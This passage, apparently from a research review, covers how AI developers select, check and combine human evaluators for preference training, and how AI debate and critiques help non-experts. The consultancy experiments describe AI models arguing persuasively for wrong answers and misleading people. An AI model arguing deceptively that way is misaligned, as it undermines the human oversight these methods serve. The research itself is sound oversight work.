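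*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports the opposite for people with much more exposure. Five frequent users with no special training read 300 non-fiction articles, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one. They often cited words that chatbots overuse in their explanations, but also formality and a lack of originality.

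One explanation is that regular chatbot use trains people to recognise machine-written text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft every day sees hundreds of examples they know a machine wrote, while Clark and colleagues' participants saw a handful. But the studies differ in other ways. Newer chatbots may have a more recognisable style than GPT-3 had, and a majority vote of five people is usually more accurate than one person's judgement. Five frequent users are also too few to represent all frequent users, and people who are good at noticing differences in prose may be more likely to use chatbots for writing.

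The contrast gives developers a reason to ask applicants about their experience with AI text as well as their degrees. But recognising AI text is a different skill from judging it. An evaluator who spots phrases that chatbots overuse may be better at noticing padding but no better at noticing false claims.

### Screening, and what it selects for

Developers usually start by screening applicants. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how earlier projects did this. Some required a high-school diploma and others a university degree, while translation projects preferred people with native proficiency in both languages. Developers then checked how often applicants agreed with one another and with experts. One team kept adding to a group of "super-raters" who agreed closely with experts.

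Agreement with experts is a good test of skill when the experts know the right answer. When the question is partly one of taste, the test also selects people who share the experts' taste. For example, the right choice in a screening test might depend on a factual error in half the pairs and on style in the other half. One applicant finds 95% of the errors but agrees with the developer about style only 40% of the time, scoring 67.5% overall. Another finds 75% of the errors and agrees about style 80% of the time, scoring 77.5%. With a cut-off of 75%, like the one the InstructGPT team used, the developer would hire the second applicant and reject the first, who is much better at finding errors.

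Screening evaluators for agreement can be appropriate when they serve as what Coyne calls an extension of the developer, because shared views are then part of the job. The developer should score the factual pairs separately, ideally using errors it planted itself. Screening for agreement is unsuitable if evaluators are there to represent the public. Chaudhari and colleagues note that a chatbot meant to be helpful and harmless needs evaluators from varied backgrounds, and that a lack of variety can build biases into the model.

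### Checking evaluators once they have started

Good evaluators can become tired or careless, and their standards can drift. Clinical trials routinely check for this. *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis*, the protocol for a trial in people who also have post-traumatic stress, requires assessors to reach more than 80% agreement with the trial's coordinators on training videos before they start. A coordinator then also scores their real interviews until agreement again exceeds 80%, and the team repeats the process every four to six months.

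The routine is harder to apply to AI responses, because two careful people may prefer different ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a simple model in which an evaluator pays full attention to a share η of pairs and picks at random on the rest. The developer can estimate η by having an expert judge some of the same pairs or by showing the evaluator some pairs twice.

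Suppose that on every pair, an attentive evaluator and the expert each have a 70% chance of preferring response A. A fully attentive evaluator agrees with the expert on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. One who is attentive 80% of the time agrees on 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 50% = 56.4%. The developer would need about 7,500 expert judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small at the 5% significance level.

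For repeated pairs, Liu and colleagues give the chance of choosing the same response twice as

P(same choice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for attentive evaluators who change their minds. If δ is 0.1, the fully attentive evaluator repeats 95% of choices and the other repeats 86%. About 90 repeated pairs would be enough to detect that difference.

Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so Liu and colleagues also estimated the minimum number of expert checks for four preference datasets. Three contained many close comparisons and needed roughly 100 to 500 checks per evaluator. The fourth had mostly clear preferences and needed far fewer. The researchers point out that a company that can pay experts to check several hundred of each evaluator's choices could hire the experts to make the choices instead.

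The advantage of repeated pairs depends on δ being small, which may not be true for close comparisons. Evaluators may also remember their first answer, which would make them look more careful than they are.

More importantly, repeating pairs can catch careless evaluators, but it doesn't test what they know. The three non-experts who chose the clearer response in the dosing example would probably make the same choice again and get a perfect score. So would someone who always picks the longer response without reading either. A developer therefore also needs some pairs with known answers.

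Liu and colleagues also consider paying for quality. In their model, a bonus that rises steadily with measured agreement approaches the ideal result faster, as checks are added, than a single bonus for passing a threshold. Going from 100 checks to 1,000 cuts the shortfall about tenfold with the rising bonus and about fourfold with the threshold bonus. Either bonus could reward the wrong habit if the check only measures consistency.

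### Knowing when to ask an expert

Even a well-chosen non-expert will see some pairs they cannot judge. If they can tell which ones, the developer can send only those to an expert.

Suppose a non-expert judges 100 pairs and gets 80 right. They get 57 right of the 60 they feel sure about, and 23 right of the 40 they feel unsure about. An expert who is right 95% of the time takes over the 40 unsure pairs and gets 38 right, which brings the total to 95. If the non-expert's confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, they would get only 48 of the 60 sure pairs right, and having the expert judge the other 40 would bring the total to 86.

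To decide which pairs to send on, a developer needs evaluators who are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. An evaluator who claims to be 80% sure about every pair, and is right 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but gives the developer no way to choose between pairs. Calibration does help the developer decide where to set the limit, because judgements made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

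People can learn to be better calibrated, at least on familiar kinds of question. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people give the probability that their answers were right, 200 times in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A three-session course produced the same pattern. But the skill carried over only modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others. A developer should therefore give feedback on the same kind of comparison that evaluators will be making, and check their calibration again when the subject changes.

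Evaluators can become more confident without becoming better calibrated. In the MRI study, confidence rose along with accuracy, but Goedegebuure and colleagues do not report whether people were more accurate on the measurements they felt sure of. They also describe an earlier study by Rosenkrantz and colleagues, in which feedback made readers of prostate scans more confident without significantly improving their accuracy. If a developer relies on evaluators to ask for help when they are unsure, training of that kind could make things worse, because evaluators would ask less often while making just as many mistakes.

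The specialist researchers in TASTE agreed with outside colleagues more often when they felt confident, but mainly after discussion. A non-expert may have no reason to feel unsure. In the dosing example, the clear but dangerous responses would have seemed right to people who did not know the doses, so they would have been least likely to pass those pairs on to an expert. For subjects where this is likely, the developer can assign comparisons by topic instead, sending every comparison about the dose of a medicine to a pharmacist, however sure the non-expert feels.

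## Combining the judgments of several evaluators

Pharmacists are expensive, so a developer with thousands of dose comparisons may prefer to ask several non-experts about each one and follow the majority. This works well if the non-experts' mistakes are random, but badly if they tend to make the same ones.

### What a majority vote does to errors

In the earlier example, response A is more accurate and response B more fluent. The unreliable non-expert picks A 57% of the time and the fluency-minded one 40%. Suppose that A is the right choice and that everyone in a group is the same kind of non-expert. If they vote independently, the majority picks A this often:

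| Number of evaluators | Unreliable non-experts | Fluency-minded non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 40% |
| 25 | 77% | 16% |
| 101 | 93% | 2% |

The majority of a group of twenty-five unreliable non-experts picks A, the right answer, 77% of the time, the same as the expert alone. Each non-expert is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so the majority is right more often as the group grows. Adding people to the fluency-minded group makes its majority wrong more often, because its members tend to favour the wrong answer.

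An average accuracy above 50% doesn't rule this out. Suppose that half of the pairs are like this one and that in the other half A is better on both qualities, so that a fluency-minded evaluator picks it 88% of the time. Each evaluator is then right about 64% of the time. A majority of 25 would be right on almost every pair of the second kind but only 16% of the first, or 58% overall. That is worse than a single evaluator, and well below the 93% or so that a developer who knew only the 64% figure would expect from the majority.

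Statisticians describe errors that people share as a correlation, ρ, between their votes. It makes the average of n votes vary more than it would if the votes were independent, by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The group is therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. If ρ is 0.1, 25 evaluators are worth 25 / 3.4, or about seven. A majority of 25 unreliable non-experts would then be right about 66% of the time instead of 77%. Recruiting more people would hardly help, because with a ρ of 0.1 even an unlimited crowd is worth only ten independent evaluators and would be right about 68% of the time.

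A correlation this small is easy to miss. Two unreliable non-experts who vote independently agree on 51% of pairs like this one, and a correlation of 0.1 raises that to only 56%.

The formula is a rough guide because it ignores which pairs people get wrong together. In the mixed set of pairs above, ρ is 0.25, so by the formula 25 people count as about 3.6 independent evaluators, which suggests that the majority would be right about 70% of the time. The majority is actually right 58% of the time, because the errors are concentrated in one kind of pair. A developer should therefore measure accuracy separately for each kind of pair.

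### Pooling doctors' judgments

Medical researchers can check a group's votes against what later happened to the patient. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. On average, a radiologist recalled 76% of the women with cancer and 34% of those without. The researchers drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists, combined their separate readings by computer, and repeated this 2,500 times for each group size.

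The study tested three rules for combining radiologists' judgments. Under the majority rule, the group recalls a woman if more than half of its members would. The quorum rule sets the group's cut point for recall, which can be higher or lower than half. The third rule adds to the quorum rule by giving more weight to accurate radiologists. Under all three rules, groups found more cancers with fewer false alarms than a single radiologist did, and outperformed their best member. The gains levelled off at about nine radiologists.

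Groups of five recalled 86% of the women with cancer when the quorum was set to keep false alarms at the usual rate. When it was set to keep cancer detection at the usual rate, they recalled 23% of the women without cancer instead of 34%.

These improvements are useful but far smaller than five readers who made independent errors would produce. If every radiologist had the average rates and made independent errors, a majority vote of only three would recall 86% of women with cancer and 26% of those without. Five real radiologists did worse, presumably because some tumours are hard for everyone to see and some healthy breasts look suspicious to everyone.

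Weights matter most when evaluators differ in skill. If one evaluator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, a simple majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask the first one alone. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence of this from visual tasks and cancer diagnosis. In the paper's own study of 13 chiropractors and radiologists reading 300 spine X-rays, the largest improvement came from going from one reader to three.

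Wolf and colleagues weight each vote by the natural logarithm of the odds that the evaluator is right. This weight is 1.2 for the expert in the earlier example and 0.3 for the unreliable non-expert, so it takes more than four such non-experts to outvote the expert.

In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) studied open-ended diagnosis. On a website where doctors and medical students practise on written cases, 2,069 users diagnosed 1,572 cases. Each user gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers gave a user's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then added up each diagnosis's weights across the group. An answer counted as correct if one of the top three diagnoses matched the case author's.

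Individuals were correct 62.5% of the time and groups of nine 85.6%. Specialists in the relevant field also attempted 166 of the cases. On those cases, the specialists were correct 66.3% of the time, while groups from outside the specialty were correct 77.7% of the time with two members and 85.5% with nine.

This result shows the value of a second opinion more than the value of non-experts, because the two groups hardly differed in skill. On the same cases, one person from outside the specialty was correct 63.9% of the time, about two points below the specialist, so non-experts needed only a small gain from pooling their answers to outperform an expert.

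Pooling also works better with open-ended answers than with pairwise comparisons. If four of nine doctors name the right disease and the other five each name a different wrong one, the right disease gets the most votes. In a pairwise comparison there is only one wrong response, so all five mistaken doctors would choose it and it would win five votes to four.

### How much the crowds already knew

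In some studies of medical crowds, many members had medical training. For *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (2024), Duggan, Jin and colleagues recruited 426 users of a phone app on which anyone can label medical data for small prizes. The users watched short ultrasound clips and judged whether each showed no B-lines (bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs), separate B-lines, or B-lines that had merged into a band. The reference standard was the majority opinion of six experts.

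The method gave users immediate feedback on many clips, counted each user's votes only while that user was matching at least 80% of the known labels on recent feedback clips, and used the majority of the remaining votes as the clip's label. About a third of the 99,238 votes passed the filter.

| Clips in the test set | Crowd majority | Average single expert |
|---|---|---|
| All 198 | 87.9% | 85.0% |
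| No B-lines (138) | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Separate B-lines (36) | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Merged B-lines (24) | 79.2% | 79.2% |

The crowd matched the experts overall largely because most clips were of healthy lungs. It missed half of the separate B-lines, the subtlest category, although its shortfall there could be due to chance. The standard also favours the experts, since each helped to set it. When Duggan and colleagues scored each expert against the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8% and the crowd's barely changed.

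Seven filtered votes per clip were nearly as good as the full set, which averaged 41. Individual users levelled off at about 80% after practice, so voting brought an improvement that feedback alone had not. But the feedback could have spread errors that the best users shared, because once they had agreed on a clip that no expert had labelled, the app began to teach their answer to everyone else.

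Of the 114 users whose votes counted, 53% had medical experience, and those users cast 65% of the votes that passed the filter. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (Kentley, Weber and colleagues, 2023) used the same app for images of moles. Half of the 190 users who gave their background were physicians or medical students, so "untrained" describes their experience with the task better than their education.

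Mitry, Zutis and colleagues (2016), in *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, came closer to testing ordinary people. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, five cents an image to say whether each of 84 photographs showed a healthy retina. They used three groups of about 20: one open to any worker, one for workers with a strong record on the site, and one for workers who had first scored 80% on a training exercise. In the first two groups, the majority was right on at least 90% of both healthy and unhealthy images, but in the group with compulsory training it was right on only 62.5% of the healthy ones.

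Training had apparently made people too ready to see disease. Yet this group had the highest area under the curve (0.94), which is the chance that a random unhealthy image ranks above a random healthy one. The workers could still tell the two kinds apart, but many had lowered their threshold for calling an image unhealthy, and a majority vote cannot cancel a shift that most voters share. Requiring more votes to call an image unhealthy could have corrected the shift, and comparing images in pairs might have avoided it.

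Mitry and colleagues also showed workers the majority's answer after each image. This may have made the workers' later answers more similar, so their votes were probably not fully independent.

Crowd labelling of language began with tasks that suit ordinary readers. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) had Mechanical Turk workers judge five things: the emotion in a text, how similar two words are, whether one statement follows from another, the order of events, and which sense of a word a sentence uses. The workers' labels agreed closely with experts' on all five. The workers were not experts in linguistics, but anyone who reads English well has most of the knowledge these tasks require.

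| Material | Evaluators | Non-experts? |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Radiologists | No |
| Spine X-rays | Licensed chiropractors and radiologists | No |
| Written medical cases | Doctors and medical students | Only outside their own specialty |
| Lung ultrasound | App users, about half with medical experience | Partly |
| Images of moles | App users, many with medical training | Partly |
| Retinal photographs | Mechanical Turk workers | Probably |
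| Short texts | Mechanical Turk workers | Yes, but able readers |

The two groups closest to true non-experts succeeded on tasks where the evidence was in front of them. None of these studies asked people to judge a claim they lacked the knowledge to check, as the non-experts had to do with medicine doses.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A developer who wants to weight votes needs to know how accurate each evaluator is, usually without knowing the right answers. The standard method is the Dawid-Skene algorithm. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true answers from recorded ones. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label videos of people's expressions, sets it out in four steps:

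1. Estimate the right answer to each item from everyone's votes, for example by majority.
2. Treat those estimates as correct and calculate how often each evaluator makes each kind of error.
3. Estimate the right answers again, giving more weight to evaluators who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

For pairs of responses, step 3 uses the formula

P(left is better) = π_L × L / (π_L × L + π_R × R)

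where π_L and π_R are the estimated shares of pairs in which the left or right response is better. L is the probability that the evaluators would have voted as they did if the left response were better, and R is the same probability for the right.

Suppose the two shares are equal. One evaluator, whom the algorithm rates as 80% accurate, votes for the left response, and two whom it rates as 60% accurate vote for the right. Then L is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128 and R is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072. The left response has a 64% chance of being better, even though it lost the vote.

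The algorithm can also handle one-sided errors, because it estimates a separate error rate for each possible correct answer. If someone favours the left-hand response regardless of its content, their votes for the left will count for less than their votes for the right. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method over majority voting when evaluators have different patterns of error.

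The algorithm fails on the earlier dosing example, in which three non-experts chose the same response in all ten pairs and were wrong in six, while a pharmacist got all ten right. In step 1, the majority answer is always the non-experts' answer. In step 2, the non-experts therefore seem 100% accurate, and the pharmacist, who agreed with them on four pairs, seems 40% accurate, which is worse than chance. Step 3 gives the same answers as step 1, so the algorithm stops there and accepts six dangerous doses.

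More data of the same kind would not help, because the votes fit two explanations equally well. Either the three are right and the pharmacist is often wrong, or the pharmacist is right and the three are often wrong together. The method rules out the second explanation by assumption. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method treats evaluators' errors as independent once the right answer is known. If three people erred independently, they would be very unlikely to choose the same wrong response six times and never disagree.

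*SURF* (2020) notes that the method also assumes an evaluator's chance of error depends only on which answer is right, not on the particular item. The method therefore cannot represent a pair in which the wrong response is so clear that it misleads almost everyone.

A later model called GLAD lets items differ in how easy they are to judge. It sets the chance that an evaluator is right at 1 / (1 + e^(−a × b)), where a is the evaluator's ability and b is the item's easiness. When b is near zero, every evaluator is guessing. A misleading item would need a negative b, so that more able evaluators were wrong more often. But it is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether a large majority was right about an easy item or wrong about a misleading one.

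The starting point can determine which explanation the algorithm reaches. *SkillAggregation* (2024), a paper on combining the judgments of AI models, describes a version that starts every evaluator at an accuracy between 50% and 100%. This is reasonable for most groups, but it assumes that the majority is usually right. A few pairs with planted errors would provide independent evidence of which evaluators are accurate. If the three non-experts failed most of these pairs and the pharmacist passed, the developer could fix the answers to them in advance and let the algorithm estimate the rest.

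### Learning a reward from unequal evaluators

A developer who trains a reward model may have only one judgment per pair, so voting is impossible. The model can still combine evaluators' judgments, because it fits a single set of scores to all of them. Three papers examine how the model might account for differences in evaluators' skill, but they tested their methods only in simulations.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman found that a simulated walker learned much better when the most expert evaluator judged each pair. They found a similar effect on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the average score rose from 396 to 756. The size of that gain is uncertain because there were only five runs and the results varied widely between them.

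Daniels-Koch and Freedman also tried to avoid pairs outside everyone's expertise by choosing two similar items. This raised the walker's score from 890 to 950 but lowered the pole-balancer's to 580, perhaps because comparisons between similar items are uninformative. Balancing similarity against the reward model's uncertainty gave scores of 939 for the walker and 794 for the pole-balancer. They leave estimating real evaluators' expertise to future work.

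Freedman and colleagues also consider whether asking an evaluator is worthwhile. In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a student who wants relevant papers. Each day it either makes a recommendation or asks one of three professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. One professor answers at random, one almost at random, and one almost perfectly. The program keeps track of what it has learned and plans several steps ahead, asking only when the answer is likely to improve later recommendations.

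A professor who sometimes makes mistakes can be more useful than one who never does for measuring how much better one paper is than another. A professor who never makes a mistake will choose the better paper whether it is slightly better or much better. One with a sensitivity β of 0.5 will choose it 62% of the time if it is one point better and 92% of the time if it is five points better, so their repeated answers show how large the difference is. This is no reason to prefer a noisy evaluator if a developer only wants to know which response is better.

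Over 20 versions of the task, the program earned more when it could choose which professor to ask than when the professor was chosen at random. It also beat programs that asked questions on a fixed schedule, but Freedman and colleagues had those programs ask the professor who answers almost at random, which exaggerates the advantage of planning. In a second simulation, the evaluators were COVID-19 tests of varying price and accuracy, used in a vaccine trial. The program that chose its tests was the only one that both found the best vaccine and reduced infections. A program that never tested anyone scored slightly higher on average because it paid nothing for tests, but it never learned which vaccine worked.

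*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* learns the reward and each evaluator's β together, and allows β to be negative. It starts by treating all evaluators alike. As training proceeds, it gives more weight to evaluators whose choices agree with the learned reward and less to those whose choices seem unrelated to it, and it reverses the choices of those who consistently disagree with it. It doesn't need two people to judge the same pair.

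The evaluators' choices alone cannot show whose judgments should be reversed. Suppose response A scores 2, response B scores 1 and an evaluator has a β of 1. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% chance that the evaluator chooses A. The chance is also 73% if A scores −2, B scores −1 and β is −1. Changing the sign of every score and every β leaves all the predictions the same. But if the first set of scores is correct, a chatbot trained on the second would learn to produce the worse responses.

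*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* resolves this by starting all scores at zero, so that the first step of training works like an equal vote. With three reliable evaluators and one reversed evaluator, who always leaned the wrong way, the method found the right sign in all 200 runs. With one reliable evaluator and three reversed ones, it found the wrong sign in all 200. In a further test of every mixture of ten reliable, random and reversed evaluators, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable evaluators outnumbered reversed ones, and did about as well as chance when the numbers were equal.

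In a simulated walking task with two reliable evaluators, two random ones and one whose judgments were reversed, the method scored about 950, compared with about 850 for a version based on Dawid and Skene's error rates. However, both depend on the majority. In the dosing example, the method would probably accept the three non-experts' judgments and reverse the pharmacist's.

### Removing inconsistent evaluators

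A developer can also drop evaluators who contradict themselves, even without knowing the correct answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many judgments in AI training data don't express a stable opinion. One person scored the same exchange, a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how evaluators who score similar requests inconsistently affect group judgments. They used a dataset in which 100 evaluators scored the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. Removing the people with the highest ratios changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

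The more consistent half of the evaluators gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the group stricter. Random errors would not shift the scores in one direction like this, and a larger group with the same mix of people would not correct the shift.

This is good evidence that filtering matters, but it doesn't show that the filtered labels are better, because there was no reference standard. The measure of inconsistency is also questionable, because requests within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a careful evaluator should score them differently. Someone who marks everything about self-harm as dangerous would look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a request for help from a request for a method. Filtering by this measure might therefore remove some of the more careful evaluators.

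Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated groups of five evaluators. Groups of only consistent evaluators reached a different verdict from groups drawn from everyone on 17 requests, and groups of only inconsistent evaluators did so on 11. Some of these changes probably arise because a verdict depends on whether scores fall above or below 50.

They do not establish whether filtering improves a reward model, and they acknowledge that consistency checks cannot catch a person who consistently applies the wrong criterion. They also could not predict who would be inconsistent from age, education, politics or other traits, so a developer would have to measure inconsistency during the work.

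### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has $30 to spend on each important pair, an expert judgment costs $10 and a non-expert one costs 20 cents. The money buys three experts or 150 non-experts. For the pair in the earlier example, a majority of the three experts is right 86% of the time if their errors are independent. The accuracy of the 150 depends on what kind of errors they make:

| What $30 buys | Majority is right |
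|---|---|
| 3 experts | 86% |
| 150 unreliable non-experts, independent errors | 97% |
| 150 unreliable non-experts, correlation of 0.1 | 68% |
| 150 fluency-minded non-experts | less than 1% |

Whether non-experts make the same errors therefore matters more than the price of a judgment, and the developer should spend part of the budget on checking this. It can have experts judge a sample of each kind of pair, or plant known errors in some pairs, and then measure how often individual non-experts are right and how often a majority of them is.

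If the majority of non-experts is wrong more often than a single non-expert, the developer should spend the rest of the budget for that kind of pair on experts, even if it can then afford fewer pairs. If the majority is about as accurate as an expert and costs less, the developer should use non-experts and stop adding them once accuracy levels off, which happened at between seven and nine people in the medical studies.

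A mixture of expert and non-expert judgments is often best. Suppose non-experts are right 80% of the time and make independent errors, and an expert is right 95% of the time. The developer asks three non-experts about each pair, accepts their answer if they all agree, and otherwise pays an expert to decide. The non-experts agree on 52% of pairs and are right about nearly all of those, so overall accuracy is about 97%. The average cost is $5.40 a pair, compared with $10 for using the expert every time.

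Duggan and colleagues propose a similar scheme for ultrasound. When at least 80% of their crowd agreed on a clip, the crowd's answer matched the experts' 96% of the time. But experts disagreed with each other more on the clips that the crowd got wrong, so one expert's decision may not settle a disputed case.

The scheme's weakness is that it never checks unanimous answers. If all three non-experts make the same mistake on one pair in ten, and are as accurate as before on the rest, overall accuracy falls from 97% to 87% and no expert sees the pairs they got wrong. The developer should also send experts a random sample of the unanimous choices. If shared mistakes were that common, an expert would disagree with four or five choices out of 20, compared with about one if the non-experts' errors were independent. Once the developer knows what the pairs behind the shared mistakes have in common,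 it can send all pairs of that kind straight to experts.

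## AI assistance for non-experts and AI judges in place of experts

If three non-experts all prefer the response with the dangerous dose, asking a fourth is unlikely to help, because the fourth probably doesn't know the dose is dangerous either. An AI system could tell them and let them choose, or it could judge the two responses itself, in place of both the non-experts and the pharmacist.

### How a critique or a debate can help

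A critique is an AI system's note on possible faults in a response. In the dosing example, the critique might be that 1 gram of paracetamol every two hours comes to 12 grams a day, three times the usual adult maximum. A non-expert can do the multiplication and find the maximum on the packet.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an early success from 2022, when Saunders and colleagues found that AI critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. But summaries are fairly easy to check, and a critique of a medical answer could itself be wrong.

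In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and an evaluator decides which is right. The hope is that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the evaluator can question a single AI that argues for one answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, give an example about someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed. This person has to choose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. One is that it limited an existing market for supersonic flight (true), and the other is that it concentrated on exploratory research (false). The debate has four steps:

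1. The evaluator picks a statement and gives their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 each defend one statement in up to 100 words, without seeing the other's argument.
3. Each copy reads what the other wrote and replies, until both have had three turns.
4. The evaluator reads the whole exchange, chooses again and gives a new confidence rating.

The copy defending the true statement might mention that Concorde carried paying passengers, which is the fact the evaluator lacked. The other copy then has to explain it away. In a consultancy where the AI defends the false statement, Concorde may never come up unless the evaluator thinks to ask.

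### Two experiments in which debate helped

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. The researchers recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half who were sceptical of it. Each person judged a claim true or false, spent three rounds reading arguments from GPT-4o and asking questions, then judged it again. In 448 sessions, two copies of the model debated each other. In another 448, a single copy acted as a consultant and argued for an answer that the researchers picked at random, so the answer was wrong about half the time.

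Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people who accepted the consensus, final accuracy was 15 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, the advantage was about 5 points, which could be due to chance. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, people kept that answer only 49% of the time.

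Carro and colleagues tested non-experts on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about. About half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

The 16-point rise is less impressive than it looks. Of the 92 people, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 did the second time. If all 92 had guessed at random, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started well below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen on average even if its members had answered at random the second time. The consultancy group had no such room to improve. Two further groups read debates before discussing them, and both started near 50%. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points from reading alone, though neither rise was statistically significant.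 The average gain across the three debate groups was about 10 points, which is probably a better estimate than 16.

People's confidence after a debate was a useful guide to whether their answers were right. In the debate group and one of the discussion groups, 61% of all answers were right, but among answers given with a confidence of at least 85, 75% were. A developer could accept these confident answers and send the rest to an expert, but only 28% of answers met the threshold. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

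### An experiment with a stronger baseline

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) let the AI argue for whichever answer it would choose, which is called open consultancy. The AI was right on three questions out of four. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). They then questioned the AI freely and answered again. Before the conversation, half of them read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate.

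Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, so people learned from the AI, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall (73% with them, 69% without). It did help on questions the AI got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis.

In the second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received an AI-written list of things to look up. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Ten people who did the research with no AI help also averaged 73%. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful, so better suggestions might have helped.

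Research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that confirmation bias led people to take support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion.

### What each baseline measures

| Study | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Always accepting the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63% | 70% | – |
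| Rahman and colleagues | Assigned consultancy | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41% | 58% | – |
| Carro and colleagues | Assigned consultancy | 51% | 49% | about 50% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Open consultancy | 55% | 69% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Open consultancy and both arguments | 55% | 73% | 75% |

(The 55% is for both of the last two groups together. A debate offers no single answer to accept.)

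In assigned consultancy, the AI argues for wrong answers as often as right ones, which makes it a sensible test if the worry is that the AI may be deceptive. Open consultancy is closer to how people use chatbots today, since a chatbot normally gives the answer it rates as best. Debate could easily beat assigned consultancy but lose to open consultancy.

The COVID-19 results show how much the choice matters. By the study's figures, people were right 84% of the time after hearing a consultant with the right answer and 37% of the time after hearing one with the wrong answer. If the consultant had been right 75% of the time, and people had reacted in the same way, their accuracy would have been

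0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%

which is slightly above the 70% for debate. The two methods would break even with a consultant that was right about 70% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because an AI may argue differently for an answer it would have chosen itself. Still, debate's advantage over consultancy in these studies depends heavily on how often the consultant was wrong.

None of the three studies compared non-experts who had AI help with experts who had none. They show that AI help can improve a non-expert's judgment, but not that it makes that judgment as good as an expert's.

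### When the help contains something new

Help is useful only if it contains something the evaluator lacks and the evaluator uses it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic problems, with AI models as the evaluators. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right.

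Adding the critic gave better verdicts than open consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the weaker model at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the weaker model usually checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage at this, and the weaker model tended to summarise its claims without checking them. These differences may explain when a critic helps, but five pairings are too few to confirm it. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, so a developer may not need to run a full debate.

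People can also fail to use the help they get. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that when the AI showed evaluators a wrong verdict with its reasoning, they checked facts less accurately than they would have alone. Debate neither helped nor harmed them, possibly because they ignored it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) recommends having the person and the AI judge each case separately, then combining their judgments. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets tested, from medical diagnosis to spotting misinformation.

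### AI judges compared with specialists

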